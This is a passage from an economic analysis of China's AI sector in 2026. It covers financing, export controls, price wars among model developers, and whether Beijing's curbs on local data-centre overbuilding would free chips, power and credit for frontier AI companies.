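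How far restraint reaches also depends on the company. Banks lend readily to the largest ones. ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September 2026, and Tencent's long-term yuan loans in 2025 had a median interest rate of 2.8 per cent, according to the TOP Innovation Zone Research Institute, a Chinese commentary account that reviewed Rhodium's study in November. Banks favour data centres as collateral and require less disclosure than bond investors do.

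Independent developers own little that a bank would accept as collateral, since most of their value lies in a few hundred researchers, so they have to sell shares. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least another $12 billion in October with Tencent's backing. Tencent invested roughly that much in all of 2025.

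Even so, Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company "simply can't afford to train the largest models". Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, estimates that Chinese AI companies have access to about a tenth as much money as American ones. The Chinese companies' funding also depends on the stock market. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology shares, fell by 43 per cent between late July and late November 2026.

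American export controls explain the chip shortage better than Beijing's warnings about overinvestment do. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it moved to block the rental of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Within days, Tencent and Alibaba warned that the new rule would slow their growth in AI. Neither company seems to have blamed Beijing's campaign against duplicated projects.

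Beijing can restrain the large developers when it wants to. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. That instruction fits Beijing's wish to build up Chinese chipmakers better than it fits a worry about waste. Separate safety rules for developers mostly apply when a company releases a model.

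Most of the tools that Beijing uses against local overbuilding do not work on the companies that build the most capable models. Alibaba, for example, has no special-purpose bond quota that Beijing could cut, and its chief executive is not a local official whose promotion Beijing could withhold. Controls on large data centres do apply to Alibaba, but they steer new building towards places such as Ulanqab and Zhongwei, where the big technology companies already want to build.

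The state's money also goes mainly to parts of the industry other than model developers. Government funds and investment companies have supplied 47 per cent of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14 per cent. Private investors mostly pay for large models. Rhodium expects the state to keep favouring chips over frontier developers. If so, a province that cuts its AI investments will hurt chip and server companies first.

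### Price wars between AI companies

Competition between Chinese AI companies looks a lot like involution. The TOP institute reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users and earns less than 1 million yuan a day from them, mostly in shopping commissions. That is less than 0.005 yuan per user. A standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models, compared with $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best models.

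A company with a more efficient model can charge less and still make money, so low prices are not always a sign of waste. DeepSeek reportedly keeps 83 per cent of what customers pay to use its models through other software, before research and other costs. But Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's fell from 25 to 18 per cent. Alibaba lost 14 billion yuan on AI applications in one quarter, on revenue of 3 billion.

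In 2025 the industry ministry pressed solar companies to stop cutting prices, but no regulator appears to have pressed AI companies to do the same. Higher prices for models would work against AI Plus.

Most developers and cloud companies nevertheless raised their prices in 2026. Around May, Doubao tested monthly subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan, which provoked an outcry from users who feared that the free version would get worse. In August, DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging more at busy times. Demand was growing faster than the supply of good chips, so these increases can be explained without the anti-involution campaign. Peak pricing in particular is a common response to having too many customers at certain hours.

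The campaign could help AI developers such as Alibaba, which pays for much of its AI with profits from online shopping. The adjusted profit of its e-commerce business fell by 44 per cent in the year to March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan that included the food-delivery war of 2025. If Beijing managed to end the price war, Alibaba would have more money for chips.

### Whether closing weak centres would speed up frontier work

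If Beijing is redirecting AI spending, its campaign against weak local projects might even speed up the most advanced work. Fewer county data centres would leave more chips, electricity and money for the companies doing that work, though how much they gain would depend on whether they can use what the local projects give up.

The companies that build the most capable models could use very little of the equipment already in local centres. Moving it into one building would not help much, because chips from different makers run different software and connect in different ways. Even chips from one maker may be too slow or have too little memory. Moonshot's K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so a centre would need at least 44 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model, and fast connections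 between all of them.

Local centres could still take over simpler work. CAICT says small centres are good enough for running many finished models and for fine-tuning smaller ones, or adapting them to a particular job. If a hospital moved its medical assistant from Alibaba's cloud to a local centre, Alibaba could use the freed chips for training. But the local centre would have to stay open and improve its software. If it closed, the hospital's work would go back to Alibaba.

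Future chip production offers a larger potential gain. If local state companies stopped ordering chips from little-known brands, SMIC could use some of its advanced production line for Huawei's chips or Alibaba's own designs. By Saige Dadao's figures, companies other than Huawei and Cambricon get about 46 per cent of that line's output, or 1.2 million chips a year. Switching a tenth of this to better chips would yield about 120,000 a year, assuming each chip takes up the same amount of capacity. That would be enough for several very large clusters but less than a tenth of the 1.6 million shortfall.

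The real gain could be smaller, because some of those 1.2 million chips already go to large internet companies. Restraint also has a longer-term drawback, because some of the small brands might eventually produce a good alternative to Huawei, and local governments are among the few customers willing to buy their early products.

Electricity matters less than chips. China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, and the TOP institute says that America lacks power while China lacks chips. Closing a data centre in Gansu would free some electricity, but Alibaba does not need it. Freeing electricity would help more in a popular hub such as Ulanqab, where companies have signed for far more computing than the local electricity supply could run.

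Money would not move easily either, because the credit freed when banks stop lending to local state companies would mostly go to companies that already have little trouble borrowing. A bank can lend more to ByteDance, which already borrows cheaply, but it will not lend much to Moonshot, which has few assets to pledge. Moonshot would need to sell shares, and a bank cannot simply buy them with money it would otherwise have lent.

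Tighter credit could also spread from weak projects to good ones, most likely through finance leasing. A leasing company buys the chips and the operator pays in instalments, or the operator raises cash by selling chips it already owns and renting them back. CAICT found that 54.3 per cent of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 used finance leasing, according to the TOP institute. When one heavily indebted operator in Sichuan went bankrupt, 15 licensed leasing companies suffered losses in the second quarter.

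A leasing company that has lost money on chips it could not sell may ask every operator for a larger deposit, including one whose customers are leading AI developers. Rents would then rise, affecting Moonshot and DeepSeek sooner than Alibaba, which can pay for its own data centres. Local governments are also important customers for Z.ai, so tighter local budgets could reduce its sales even if it rented no chips from them.

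The damage could also spread through the stock market. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reported the Study Times warning of 25 November alongside falls of up to 24.7 per cent in chipmakers' shares. Investors may have taken the warning as a sign that Beijing would cut orders for chips. But the STAR 50 had been falling since late July, so the warning cannot have started the decline. The new American rule was also in the news during the same weeks.

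Lenders had not turned against AI companies in general by the autumn. In September 2026, Beijing's city government launched a programme that helps technology companies use their token consumption to get loans, according to Sixth Tone's *Token of Trust* (2026). It is meant for companies that struggle to get ordinary loans, and a general tightening of credit would hurt those companies first.
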